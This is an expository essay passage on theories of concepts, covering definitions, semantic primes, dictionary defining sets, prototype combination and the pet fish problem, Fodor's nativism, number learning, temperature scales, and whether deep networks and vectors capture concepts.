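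A defender can reply that people know the definitions without being able to state them. We might then expect experiments to show some effect of the definitions. If CONVINCE consists of CAUSE TO BELIEVE, thinking it should take more mental work than thinking BELIEVE, but according to Margolis and Laurence no experiment has found this. The lack of evidence counts mainly against the containment model, since the inferential model allows people to think CONVINCE without thinking BELIEVE.

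Hilary Putnam had a more basic objection. If we discovered that cats were robots controlled by Martians, we would probably say we had been wrong about cats, not that there had never been any. If that is right, even ANIMAL is not part of a definition of CAT, however confident we are that cats are animals.

Definitions work best for concepts that somebody has needed to define. Hampton mentions "US dollar" and "British citizen", which have a legal basis, and some words for relatives. "Sport" had no such definition in 2015, when the English Bridge Union went to the High Court because Sport England would not recognise bridge as a sport. Recognition would have made bridge eligible for lottery grants. One argument compared the amount of physical activity in bridge with that in rifle shooting.

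### A small stock of primes

Gottfried Leibniz believed that all human beings share a set of simple concepts, which he called "the alphabet of human thoughts". The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has spent half a century looking for them. As Wierzbicka (2021) recalls in *"Semantic Primitives", fifty years later*, the Polish linguist Andrzej Bogusławski revived the idea in the early 1960s, and she proposed a first list of 14 concepts in 1972. The list has since grown to 65. *Anna Wierzbicka words and the world*, a survey of her work, reports that linguists have tested the approach on about thirty languages.

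Wierzbicka's method is to paraphrase a word in simpler words until only primes remain. For example, we could roughly paraphrase the German word "Schadenfreude" as "someone feels something good because something bad happened to someone else". SOMEONE, FEEL, GOOD, BECAUSE, BAD and HAPPEN are all on her list of primes. But the paraphrase also fits a man who is pleased to inherit his aunt's house, even if he is not glad that she died. We could add a line to exclude him, and Wierzbicka's own paraphrases are often much longer than this one. The method still faces the old problem of counterexamples, but it does prevent circular definitions.

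Quillian's estimate of 50 to 100 elementary scales was close to Wierzbicka's number of primes, but the two lists would have little in common. The prime BECAUSE, for example, is not a value on any sensory scale, yet the paraphrase of "Schadenfreude" relies heavily on it.

### How many words a dictionary needs

Another way to look for a basic vocabulary is to count the words someone must already know to learn all the others from a dictionary. Imagine a dictionary of six words. "Big" and "small" define each other, as do "plant" and "fruit". The definition of "berry" uses "small" and "fruit", and the definition of "melon" uses "big" and "fruit". A learner who knows none of the words can't get started, but one who knows "big" and "fruit" can look up "small" and "plant", then "berry" and "melon". Two words are enough here because they include one from each pair that define each other.

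Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, did this for four English dictionaries. They drew each dictionary as a network, with an arrow from every word to the words it helps define. Then they removed the words that define nothing ("berry" and "melon" in our example), and repeated this until no such words were left. They called what remained the Kernel. The words in the Kernel are enough to define the rest of the dictionary, but not all of them are needed, so the last step was to look for the smallest set of words whose removal breaks every circle of definitions.

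| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest defining set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | about 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | about 1,396 |

The smallest sets contain 1.3 to 1.5 per cent of the words. The figures for the two larger dictionaries are approximate, because no known method solves the problem quickly in general, and several days of computing produced only near-optimal answers. The compilers of the Cambridge and Longman dictionaries meant to write every definition in a controlled vocabulary of 2,000 words, though they did not always keep to it, and fewer than 500 words would have been enough to start from.

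An earlier study from the same group, *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (Picard, Lord and colleagues, 2013), gives a reason to treat the exact figures with caution. It also found a Kernel of about 10 per cent, but its smallest sets were about half the size of the Kernel, while those in the later study are closer to a sixth of it.

These results are good evidence that a small set of words can define a whole vocabulary, but they do not identify an alphabet of thought, because each dictionary has a vast number of smallest sets, all the same size. Our example has four, since either word from each pair will do. Still, the words in the Kernel are not arbitrary. Most belong to a large cluster of words that define one another, and on average people learn these words younger and use them more often than the rest of the dictionary. This cluster cannot define everything by itself, so each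 smallest set also includes words from outside it, which tend to be more concrete.

Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues also treated each definition as an unordered collection of words, ignoring grammar and small words such as "if" and "off", and used only the first meaning of each word. Their count therefore depends on the assumption that anyone who knows the important words in a definition can understand it. They also accepted the dictionary's definitions as written. A definition of "game" can help a learner even if it has exceptions like those Wittgenstein raised.

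### The pet fish problem

Prototypes avoid the search for exact definitions, but they are harder to combine. Suppose that people rate a guppy at 0.4 as an example of a pet, 0.5 as an example of a fish, and 0.95 as an example of a pet fish. Fuzzy set theory, a kind of mathematics in which things can belong to a set to some degree, has a simple rule for "and", which is to take the lower of the two ratings:

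min(0.4, 0.5) = 0.4.

The rule makes sense for truth, because "it is a pet and a fish" should never be truer than "it is a pet". But its prediction about the guppy is badly wrong. Multiplying the ratings gives 0.2 and averaging them gives 0.45, so neither prediction is much better.

Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith, who raised the problem in 1981, then argued against every formula of this type. A shape halfway between a circle and a square is an equally good example of either, so suppose it is rated 0.5 as each, and r as something round. A formula f that uses only the ratings of the parts must give f(r, 0.5) for both "round circle" and "round square". But the shape is a much better round square than round circle, so the ratings of the parts do not contain enough information to rate the combination.

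Kamp and Partee (1995), in *Prototype theory and compositionality*, argue that many of the difficulties come from fuzzy set theory itself. Its rule for "and" does give strange results even without prototypes. If our guppy is a pet to degree 0.4, it is a non-pet to degree 0.6, so the rule makes it "a pet that is not a pet" to degree 0.4, when the degree should be 0. This is a fair objection to the rule, but the argument about the round square does not depend on any particular rule.

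A better approach is to combine the descriptions first and then compare the guppy with the result. PET brings to mind something furry to stroke, and FISH something to eat. The combined description, PET FISH, drops both expectations, so a guppy can match it better than it matches PET or FISH alone.

### What people do with combined categories

Hampton's experiments suggest that people do combine descriptions in this way, even where logic seems to require something else. In one, 36 people judged which of 43 activities were sports and which were games. Four weeks later they judged which belonged to a combined category, either "sports which are games" or "games which are sports". Logically, they should have accepted only the activities they had put in both categories, but they also accepted 25 per cent of the games they had said were not sports, and 54 per cent of the sports they had said were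 not games.

If people had changed their minds in the four weeks, we would expect many errors in the other direction too, but they rejected only 11 per cent of the activities they had put in both categories. Hampton also checked whether people were just reluctant to say no too often. He added activities to the second list so that about half the answers should have been yes, and it made no difference.

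Martin Jönsson found the same effect with videos. Everyone who watched one video agreed that the man in it was smoking, and 39 per cent agreed that he was walking. Yet 70 per cent agreed that he was smoking and walking, very close to the average of the other two figures. Hampton found that people also depart from logic when they judge "or". Nobody called a mushroom a fruit and half the participants called it a vegetable, but 90 per cent said that it was either a fruit or a vegetable.

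Hampton explains the results for "and" with a simple model. Suppose categories A and B each have three typical features, and anything with at least two of a category's features belongs to it. The combined category pools the six features and requires at least four. Something with all three features of A and one feature of B has four, so it belongs to the combination even though it does not belong to B. A very good example of a sport can therefore count as a sport that is also a game, although it is hardly a game.

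Pooling features is only the first step, because people also drop some features and add new ones. When Hampton asked people to describe pets that are also birds, they dropped "cuddly" from pets and "fly south in winter" from birds. They added that pet birds live in cages and talk, which is not typical of either pets or birds. Nobody could infer the cages from PET and BIRD alone. People presumably remember pet shops, or work out that an uncaged bird would escape.

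### The objection from composition

In *The red herring and the pet fish*, Fodor and Lepore (1996) argue that results like these are a reason to give up the idea that concepts are prototypes. Concepts must be compositional, they argue, because people can form an unlimited number of them. Prototypes are not compositional, so concepts are not prototypes. Fodor and Lepore consider this conclusion "as near to certain as anything in cognitive science ever gets". Fodor also pointed out that many complex concepts have no prototype. For example, there may be a typical grandmother, but not a typical grandmother most of whose grandchildren are married to dentists.

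The second argument is less damaging than it looks, because few psychologists think that a prototype is all there is to a concept. *Combining Prototypes*, which models adjective-noun phrases, explicitly allows for complex concepts without prototypes. Hampton and Jönsson add that context can supply a prototype. "Not a cat" brings little to mind by itself, but it might bring more if the subject were pets or Christmas presents.

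They answer the first argument by changing the principle so that the content of a complex concept depends on general knowledge as well as on its parts and how they fit together. They argue that unlimited thought only requires rules that people can apply again to the results. A rule that draws on general knowledge can work this way, and people can go from "apartment dog" to "apartment dog coat" and beyond. General knowledge also explains why "Ice-cream loves Mary" is harder to understand than "Mary loves John". An atomist could reply that we know the sentence about ice cream is absurd because we understand it perfectly well.

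A theory of combination that appeals to general knowledge risks being able to explain any result. It can limit this risk by specifying where general knowledge comes in. Thagard (1984), in *Rules for Conceptual Combination*, proposed three kinds of rules for selecting what carries over into the new concept. The "pure" rules consider only what is already in the old concepts. Hampton and Jönsson found that the old concepts keep a predictable influence. People are less sure that young jungle ravens are black than that ravens are, but the properties they consider most true of the plain noun tend to remain the most true of the longer phrase.

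The reply seems right about what people expect of a pet fish, but less convincing about what "pet fish" means. Someone who has never seen an aquarium might imagine a trout in the bath and still understand the phrase. Hampton and Jönsson allow for this distinction. They suggest that people can combine prototypes either by merging them into one new prototype or by keeping both intact and joining them with a logical "and". People who don't know what a flug or a loki is will still agree that a flug which is also a loki is a flug. They appear to use the logical "and" when the form of a sentence makes the logic obvious, and to merge prototypes when they are thinking about sports or birds.

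### Combination as a formal operation

Clark, Lerchner and colleagues (2021), in *Formalising Concepts as Grounded Abstractions*, give a mathematical account of combination that stays close to logic. They treat a concept as an assignment of values to some of the available features. If the features are colour, shape, weight and position, then

CANNONBALL = {colour: black, shape: circle, weight: heavy}.

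The concept leaves position open, so a cannonball can be anywhere. Concept D is at least as specific as concept C, written C ⊑ D, if D contains every feature and value in C. The combination of C and D, written C ⊔ D, is the concept that meets two conditions:

C ⊑ C ⊔ D and D ⊑ C ⊔ D;

if C ⊑ E and D ⊑ E, then C ⊔ D ⊑ E.

The first condition requires the combination to keep everything in C and D. The second requires it to be the least specific concept that does so. If C is a black circle and D is anything heavy, the result is CANNONBALL. A heavy black circle at the top left meets the first condition but fails the second, because it includes a position, which is not part of C or D.

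If two concepts give different values to the same feature, they can't be combined. A red balloon is light and a cannonball is heavy, so nothing can be both. When the values are ranges, two concepts can be combined if their ranges overlap. Suppose that on a sourness scale from 0 to 10, citrus fruit fall between 2 and 9 and sour things between 6 and 10. Sour citrus fruit must then fall between 6 and 9. The overlap of two ranges has no gaps, so the combined concept stays convex, as Gärdenfors wanted natural properties to be.

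This account doesn't combine PET and FISH the way people do. If PET includes being warm and FISH includes being cold, the combination is undefined, whereas a person would drop one of the features. We could avoid the clash by giving PET a range of temperatures wide enough for every possible pet. PET FISH would then be defined, but it would contain very little information and leave out typical features such as living in a goldfish bowl. The account therefore suits concepts with strict conditions better than concepts with typical features. Clark and colleagues knew they had described only a minimal way to combine simple perceptual concepts, and they left concepts such as TIGER and DEMOCRACY to future work.

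### Why a list of parts is not enough

In Clark and colleagues' system, C ⊔ D is always the same as D ⊔ C, but order matters in noun compounds. A houseboat is a boat, while a boathouse is a building. The parts are the same, so the difference must come from the mode of combination, which determines which concept modifies the other. Order mattered even in Hampton's experiments, where people did not treat "tools which are weapons" as equivalent to "weapons which are tools". Noun compounds also leave the listener to supply the relation between the concepts. An apartment dog is a dog that lives in an apartment, while a dog coat is a coat for a dog.

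Attributes alone are not enough, mainly because they can't express relations. The list JOHN, LOVE, MARY is the same whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John. Giving John the attribute of loving Mary doesn't remove the relation if that attribute consists of LOVE and MARY. If the attribute has no parts, we need a separate one for each combination of verb and name. With the 20 names and 10 verbs from earlier, we would need 200 unconnected attributes instead of 10 relations, and each new person would require 10 more. Knowing what it is to love Mary would also not help someone understand what it is to love Bill.

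The research on dictionaries takes for granted that the learner knows how to combine words. Someone who knew the 373 words from the Cambridge dictionary but not how to combine them could not use the definitions. Wierzbicka's theory covers more of what a learner needs, because it includes a universal grammar as well as the primes. Both approaches require the learner to have some concepts already. In the six-word dictionary, someone who knows only "big" can learn "small" but never "fruit". Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues assume that people learn the first words through their senses, by trying to sort things and finding out whether they were right.

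## Concepts that may not be buildable from earlier ones

Jerry Fodor thought that nobody could acquire their first concepts by sorting things and finding out whether they were right. He pointed to a common psychology experiment in which a participant picks out the cards that are "flurg", a made-up word, and the experimenter tells her after each card whether she was right. She first guesses that "flurg" means circular, but some circles turn out not to be flurg. Eventually she tries green and makes no more mistakes. Psychologists described this as learning a concept. Fodor replied that she must have had the concept GREEN all along, since she needed it to make the right guess and to notice which cards supported it.

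He turned this into a general argument, first in *The Language of Thought* (1975). Laurence and Margolis (2002), in *Radical Concept Nativism*, set it out in steps that come to roughly this:

1. Miracles and brain surgery aside, people either learn a concept or are born with it.
2. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about it and testing them.
3. Learners can only state a hypothesis in concepts they already have, so any concept they learn must be a combination of those.
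4. The concepts behind single words are not combinations of other concepts.
5. Therefore people are born with the concepts behind single words.

An adult knows at least 60,000 words, so on this view everyone starts life with at least 60,000 concepts, including MODEM and CARBURETTOR. People would learn only combinations such as BIG BLACK CAT.

The fourth step depends on the poor record of definitions. Fodor's own example was the verb "paint". Covering something with paint is not enough, because a paint factory that explodes and covers some bystanders has not painted them. A person has to do it on purpose, since someone who kicks over a bucket of paint and covers her shoes has not painted them. But Michelangelo deliberately covered the Sistine Chapel ceiling with paint, and he was painting a picture, not painting the ceiling. We could add that covering the surface must be the painter's main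 intention, but then Michelangelo paints his brush every time he dips it. Laurence and Margolis note that "he painted his brush" may be odd to say rather than false. Even so, the attempt to define the verb went badly, although the definition was allowed to use the noun "paint".

Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have foreseen carburettors, which is a good reason to think the argument goes wrong somewhere but does not show where. Other critics attacked the second step. People can learn to avoid a food after a single bad experience, without testing any hypothesis, and David Hume thought that we get the idea of a winged horse by imagining one. Laurence and Margolis show that Fodor does not need the second step, only the claim that every concept is either innate or built from primitives. If the concepts behind single words have no parts, they were not built, so they must be innate.

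This version of Fodor's argument is awkward for anyone who thinks that learners build nearly all their concepts from a few primitives, because they already agree with him that a concept must be either built or innate. They have to show that DOG and PAINT have parts, perhaps by treating them as prototypes. Laurence and Margolis instead argue that people can acquire new primitive concepts.

### Acquiring a primitive concept

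They take a theory of what gives a concept its content and ask how someone could come to meet its conditions. They chose Fodor's own theory, on which DOG is about dogs because dogs reliably cause people to think DOG. Other things, such as a large cat on a dark night, can cause the same thought, but only because dogs do. If dogs never made anyone think DOG, cats would not either, but dogs would still do so even if cats did not. On this theory, someone can have the concept without holding any particular belief about dogs.

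Margolis (1998), in *How to Acquire a Concept*, compares a concept to a labelled file. Most theorists think that the file's contents determine its label. Fodor thinks that the label depends on how the file is connected to things outside the filing cabinet. Margolis calls whatever maintains this connection a sustaining mechanism, and the contents still matter because they can be part of one. For example, a physicist's knowledge of theory and experiments can connect her PROTON file to protons. Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, but he could still think about elms because he was willing to rely on people who could tell them apart.

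Laurence and Margolis describe how a child could set up a mechanism of this sort for a kind of animal she has never seen before, such as a dog. She sees a dog, perhaps hears a new noun, and opens a new file. She records how the dog looks, sounds and moves, giving most weight to its shape. She also assumes that animals of one kind share a hidden nature, which counts for more than their appearance. She therefore applies the concept to other dogs, and withdraws it from a realistic toy when she finds out what it is. This connects her file to dogs in the way Fodor's theory requires.

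Some evidence suggests that children have both tendencies. Nancy Soja, Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke showed two-and-a-half-year-olds a T-shaped piece of brass pipe and called it "my blicket". Asked for another blicket, the children preferred a T-shape made of a different material over a few fragments of the original. Barbara Landau and her colleagues called a U-shaped wooden object "a dax". Three-year-olds accepted as daxes 95 per cent of objects with the same shape, but also 60 per cent of those with a different shape, so the preference is far from strict. Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman asked four- and five-year-olds to imagine a dog without its fur, and then a dog without its blood and bones. The children more often said that losing the insides would stop it being a dog. They did not make this distinction for containers such as jars.

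If Fodor's theory of content is roughly right, this answers his general claim that nobody could acquire a new primitive concept. Laurence and Margolis admit that the theory has serious problems, but they think the same method would work with other theories. A defender of Fodor could say that seeing a dog merely switches on a concept that was there from birth. That seems implausible if the file is connected to dogs only because of what the child has recorded about them.

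The answer also limits what comparison can explain. The child uses representations she already has of shape, sound and movement to acquire DOG, and she compares each new animal with ones she has seen. But none of these representations is part of DOG, and she could later replace every entry in the file and still have the same concept.

### How many meanings a child can consider

A preference for shape matters because examples alone narrow down a word's meaning very slowly. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, make this point by counting possible meanings. Suppose a picture consists of two dots, each black or white. There are 2² = 4 possible pictures, and a word could apply to any selection of them, so it has 2⁴ = 16 possible meanings. Each time someone tells us whether the word applies to a new picture, we can rule out half the remaining meanings. We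 therefore need four answers, one for each possible picture, to get down to a single meaning.

Wentworth and Lorell imagine a child whose view of the world is a picture with a million bits. There are 2^1,000,000 possible pictures, and a word could apply to any set of them, so it has 2^(2^1,000,000) possible meanings. To find the right one, the child would have to be told whether the word applies to every possible picture. The number of pictures has over 300,000 digits, while the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Earlier answers wouldn't help her guess the next one, because the word applies to any given new picture under exactly half of the remaining meanings.

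Children often learn a word from a few examples. Three yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2³ = 8 possibilities, so a child who learns a word from three answers must in effect be choosing among very few candidates. An enormous number of meanings could still be possible in principle, as long as nearly all of them start out too improbable for her to consider seriously. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) describe a similar idea in research on word learning, where the learner rules out some meanings in advance because they match no natural concept that she has. "Yellow until next Tuesday, and blue after that" would be one such meaning.

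Fodor could welcome this result, since it implies that the possible meanings are mostly narrowed down before the child hears the word. But it doesn't establish whether the remaining candidates came from evolution or from the child grouping things she had no words for. Wentworth and Lorell favour grouping, and they ran a small test of whether two learners would arrive at the same groups. A standard program sorted about 150 iris flowers into groups twice, using four measurements of each flower and starting from a different point each time. Knowing a flower's group in one run was usually enough to predict its group in the other, and reduced the uncertainty from about 1.57 bits to 0.22. Two people whose groups match this well could attach the same word to the same group after one example. But the test made agreement easy, because both runs used the same method, flowers and measurements.

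### From "three" to all the counting words

Shape does not help in learning numbers, because seven spoons do not look like seven sheep. Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist, used number as her main example in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), where she argues that children can acquire concepts they could not have expressed before, through a process she calls bootstrapping. As Clatterbuck and Gentry summarize her account in *Learning incommensurate concepts*, babies start with two systems that deal with quantity, neither of which can represent exactly seven. One keeps track of individual objects exactly, but only up to three or four. The other estimates the size of larger collections, and how well it tells two collections apart depends on the ratio of their sizes, so 5 and 10 are about as easy to distinguish as 50 and 100.

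Children then memorise the counting words in order. At first "one, two, three, four" means no more to them than "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". Carey calls such a list a placeholder, because the child learns how the words are related to one another before learning what they mean. The philosopher Ned Block had described a similar experience from his first physics course, where he learned to use "force", "mass" and "acceleration" together without defining them in words he already knew. Carey does not count Block's experience as true bootstrapping, but it shows that someone can learn the relations first.

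Karen Wynn tested what the counting words mean to children by asking them for a certain number of objects. Between 24 and 30 months, children learn to hand over one object when asked for one. When asked for any other number, they grab more than one, apparently at random. They stay at this stage for six months to a year, then learn "two", and some months later "three". At about three and a half, they can suddenly give the right number of objects for any word they can count to, without spending months on "five". Carey's explanation is that they notice an analogy between moving one word along the counting list and adding one object to the collection.

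Georges Rey objected that this explanation is circular. To notice the analogy, the child has to think that each collection is one greater than the last, which is the concept Carey wants to explain. Jacob Beck replied that the child can follow a procedure without having a concept of it. A child who knows the first three number words can match a collection against a mental model of one, two or three things. She finds that a "one" together with another "one" makes a "two", and that a "two" with a "one" makes a "three". The general idea of adding one only emerges when she lines these results up with the list. Beck avoids the obvious circularity, but he doesn't explain in detail how the child notices what the results have in common, which is the most important step.

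Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield raised a different problem in 2006. Even if the child notices the pattern, her evidence fits number systems other than ours. Suppose the counting words in some language run up to "twenty" and then go back to "eleven", so that twenty-one things are counted as "eleven". A child who understands only "one", "two" and "three" has seen nothing that rules this out, because moving to the next word still corresponds to adding one object. She must have some other reason for expecting the numbers not to loop.

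One possible reason is that a looping system is more complicated. *Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2012) presents a computer model of a child searching for a rule that connects collections with number words. The model builds rules out of simple operations, such as checking whether a collection has one, two or three members, removing a member, and finding the next word on the list. A rule can also apply itself to a smaller collection. The model scores rules higher if they are short and if they predict the words it is given. Under the best rule for counting, the word for a single thing is "one". For a larger collection, the rule removes a thing, finds the word for what is left, and moves to the next word. Given three spoons, it removes two, one at a time, and gets "one" for the last spoon. It then moves up the list once for each spoon removed, to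 "two" and then "three".

Like children, the model learned "one", then "two", then "three", and then the whole list at once. A calculation with invented numbers shows why this could happen. Suppose the shortest rule covers only "one". Adding "two" makes a rule 8 times less probable at the start, and adding "three" makes it 8 times less probable again. The counting rule is longer still and starts out 1,024 times less probable than the shortest. Each time the learner hears a word that a rule covers, that rule becomes 7.5 times more probable relative to a rule that leaves the learner guessing.

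| Words heard | "One" only | Up to "two" | Up to "three" | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.125 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| "Two", twice | 1 | 7.0 | 0.88 | 0.055 |
| Then "three", twice | 1 | 7.0 | 49 | 3.1 |
| Then "four" and "five" | 1 | 7.0 | 49 | 174 |

The counting rule is too long to be justified by "two" alone. Once the learner has added separate clauses for "two" and "three", the counting rule is not much longer than the rule with those clauses, and it also covers the other number words. A looping rule needs an extra clause to return to "eleven", so the learner prefers the ordinary counting rule until it hears evidence for a loop. Piantadosi and colleagues found that the same model could learn a looping system when given evidence from one.

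This answers Rips and his colleagues well, and explains the jump better than an unexplained analogy does. But it does not refute Fodor, because the model could express the counting rule from the beginning and only had to find it. It does show that the innate part can be modest, since a learner who starts with a few operations on small collections does not need an innate concept of SEVEN. The rule also works only as far as the list of number words goes, so it does not explain how anyone comes to believe that numbers never end.

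### Changing the dimensions

Clatterbuck and Gentry think that Fodor's problem arises in another form for similarity spaces, even though a learner can find a new region in such a space without stating any hypothesis. If every concept has to be a convex region of a space we are born with, we can learn only concepts whose members look or sound alike. They argue that learning can change the space itself, and that a radical change makes possible concepts the old space would not have allowed.

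Imagine some As at distance 1 from the centre of a map and some Bs at distance 3, all the way round. The Bs do not form a convex region, because the point halfway between (3, 0) and (−3, 0) is (0, 0), which lies among the As. Now replace the vertical dimension y with a new one:

z = x² + y².

Every A now has a z of 1 and every B has a z of 9, so the line z = 5 separates them. The two Bs are at (3, 9) and (−3, 9), and the point halfway between them, (0, 9), is on the Bs' side of the line. The Bs can now form a natural concept, and any concepts the learner forms later will depend on the new dimension.

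Words can prompt such changes. If we arrange animals by appearance, whales will be close to fish. A child who hears people call whales, mice and bats "mammals" needs a dimension that separates these from everything else, and she then compares animals partly by whether they are mammals. Gary Lupyan and his colleagues found that even nonsense words help. They taught people to approach one kind of cartoon alien and flee from another that looked only slightly different. Those who also heard the names "leebish" and "grecious" learned faster and made fewer mistakes, although everyone had seen the same aliens equally often.

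Clatterbuck and Gentry's simplest example suggests how a concept could become primitive. In a population of humans and giraffes, height and weight rise together, so a statistical technique called principal component analysis can replace both with a single dimension, which we might call bulk. Someone who remembers the original dimensions can explain bulk in terms of them. A learner who starts with only the new dimension may not be able to, and for that learner bulk is a basic quality.

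All these new dimensions are calculated from old ones. Clatterbuck and Gentry accept that, mathematically, transforming the space may be no different from drawing a more complicated boundary in the old one, but they reply that it changes what the learner finds easy to learn next. This seems true and matters a lot in practice, but Fodor was asking what a learner could express at all. No calculation on size and sourness could produce the missing scent of the yuzu.

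Clatterbuck and Gentry apply their account to numbers using an experiment on rhesus macaques by Margaret Livingstone and her colleagues. The monkeys learned to choose the larger of two groups of 1 to 21 dots, and received a squirt of juice for every dot. They also learned a sequence of 21 symbols, in which W, for example, was the twelfth and earned twelve squirts. They made more mistakes with dots as the numbers got larger, but their accuracy with symbols did not decline in this way. They succeeded immediately when they had to choose between dots and a symbol, such as seven dots and W.

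Clatterbuck and Gentry interpret the monkeys' success to mean that the symbols turned a vague sense of quantity into a scale with equal steps. Counting words might do the same for children, who could then follow the scale beyond "three" without noticing any rule about adding one. They do not claim that children actually learn this way. The monkeys had practised with all 21 symbols, so their success does not show that such a scale would extend to new symbols by itself, as it would have to do to explain the children's sudden progress.

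### Temperature before thermometers

Quillian treated the thermometer as an example of a steady standard, but people had to invent temperature scales when they had nothing to check them against. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes how they did it in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). People first judged warmth by feel, and they accepted early instruments because liquid in a tube usually rose when things felt warmer. Then they began to trust the instruments over their senses. If one hand has been in hot water and the other in cold, lukewarm water feels cool to the first and warm to the second. A tube of liquid gives a single reading for that water, so it was reasonable to distrust the sensations.

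Such a tube orders things by warmth but does not measure how much warmer one is than another. Luce and Suppes (1974), in *Theory of Measurement*, explain that if we know only the order of things, any set of numbers that preserves the order will do. We could number three baths, from coolest to warmest, 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 2 and 50. Ordinary temperature scales leave us free to choose only the unit and the zero point, which is why we can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32.

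Instrument-makers turned an order of temperatures into a scale by marking the levels for freezing and boiling water and dividing the distance between them into equal parts. Even the fixed points needed correction, because water boils at a slightly higher temperature in a glass vessel than in a metal one. The temperature of the steam turned out to be steadier. Between the fixed points, thermometers filled with different liquids also gave different readings. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads about 44 and a water thermometer about 26. Finding out which liquid expands evenly would require knowing the true temperature, which we would need a thermometer to measure.

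In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to escape from this circle by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts and calculating what the temperature should be. Mercury thermometers came closest to the calculated temperatures, but the calculations assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault avoided this assumption by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers disagreed at high temperatures if they were made with different kinds of glass, while air thermometers agreed well even when the air in them had different densities. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature by a theory of heat engines instead of by the behaviour of any particular substance, and physicists used the theory to correct the air thermometer.

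The people who made these scales relied on concepts they already had, such as WARMER, VOLUME and EQUAL. But TEMPERATURE cannot simply have been a combination such as "the height of the mercury", because they used mercury to investigate temperature and then concluded that mercury thermometers were slightly inaccurate. Their success shows that people can use a rough standard to find a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. It does not show how a child learns a concept alone, since it took several generations of adults with increasingly good instruments.

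## Whether deep networks learn concepts or something less

A network that reliably finds the chairs in photographs has learned something about chairs, but it may not have learned the concept CHAIR. Some writers think networks do learn concepts, at least in a modest sense. Others think networks only group similar inputs, or acquire a substitute that can replace a concept in some tasks but fails in others. These writers disagree partly about what networks can do and partly about what a concept is, so the same evidence can persuade some of them and not others.

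### Abstraction by ignoring differences

John Locke's account of general ideas ran into trouble with triangles. He wrote that the general idea of a triangle could not be equilateral or any other particular kind, "but all and none of these at once". George Berkeley mocked the passage, since nobody can picture such a triangle. Buckner, in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), argues that convolutional networks show what Locke may have meant. These networks, then the standard type for recognising images, alternate between two kinds of step.

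One step is convolution. Suppose six pixels in a row have the brightness values 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9, so there is an edge in the middle. A filter takes each pair of neighbouring pixels and subtracts the left value from the right, which gives 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, where the 9 marks the edge. The network uses the same filter across the whole picture, so it does not have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each place.

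The other step is max-pooling, which puts neighbouring results into groups and keeps only the largest in each. With the first three results in one group and the last two in another, the output is 9, 0. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the row becomes 0, 0, 9, 9, 9, 9 and the filter gives 0, 9, 0, 0, 0, but the output after pooling is still 9, 0. If the edge moves one pixel to the right from its original position, the output changes to 0, 9, so a single round of pooling removes the effect of only small shifts. The next layer applies new filters to the pooled results, and after several rounds the output can stay the same despite much larger differences. Pooling the results of filters for different angles can also keep the output the same when an edge is tilted.

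Kelley objected that leaving out every difference between Peter and Paul, as Locke proposed, would leave nothing. On Buckner's account, nothing perceptible has to remain, because the network's layers only have to bring triangles of all shapes and sizes closer to one another than to squares. The general idea of a triangle is then a region of a similarity space, which covers every kind of triangle without being a picture of any. Abstraction also becomes a matter of degree. One representation is more abstract than another, for a given range of tasks, if it tolerates more of the variation that is irrelevant to those tasks.

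This changes the standard picture, in which networks build objects out of parts and parts out of edges. Buckner notes that older networks with only three layers could combine simple features just as well, but lacked an efficient way to ignore differences of position and angle. If he is right, deep networks learn to recognize objects such as chairs both by combining features and by ignoring these differences.

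The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 1991 that no program could find arbitrary chairs in arbitrary images, and he called the missing abstraction the essence of intelligence. Chairs were still the hardest of the 20 object types in a standard collection of 11,530 photographs when Buckner wrote, but several convolutional networks labelled them with an accuracy of 50 to 70 per cent. Related networks could also draw new chairs from various angles, though they needed extra layers or assumptions to restore the details that pooling discards. The method also worked beyond pictures. The networks that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo beat one of the best older programs in 85 per cent of games without searching through future moves.

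Buckner thinks that networks form categories of their own, which he calls "conceptualizations", but he does not try to show that they have concepts that different thinkers can share and apply correctly or incorrectly. He also doubts that convolution and pooling alone could discover something as abstract as number or logical validity. Many later image systems are transformers, which do not alternate convolution and pooling, so his explanation would apply to them only if some other mechanism did the same job.

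### Concepts as vectors

Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (2024), defend a broader claim, and it is mainly about people. They propose that a human concept is a vector, a list of perhaps thousands of numbers, and that its meaning comes from its relations to other vectors and from the calculations that use it. They illustrate this with a computer that has no fractions built in. It can store a/b as the pair (a, b) and add pairs by the rule

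(a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd).

If fractions are written as pairs of numbers, a half plus a third is (1, 2) + (1, 3) = (3 + 2, 6) = (5, 6), or five sixths. The first number in a pair is the numerator only because of how it is used in the rules for adding and multiplying. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that a concept such as POSTAGE STAMP similarly gets its meaning from its connections with letters, delivery and payment.

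Piantadosi and colleagues use this idea to reconcile theories that are usually rivals. A person could draw on the same vector to judge similarity, list features, reason or talk. Robins seem more typical birds than penguins because the vector for a robin is closer to the one for a bird. People produce definitions when they put concepts into words, but the concepts don't consist of those definitions, which helps explain why so few definitions survive counterexamples. The theory also covers categories that people invent on the spot, such as presents for someone who has just published a book. When the researchers informally asked language models for such presents, the suggestions included a personalised pen and literary jewellery.

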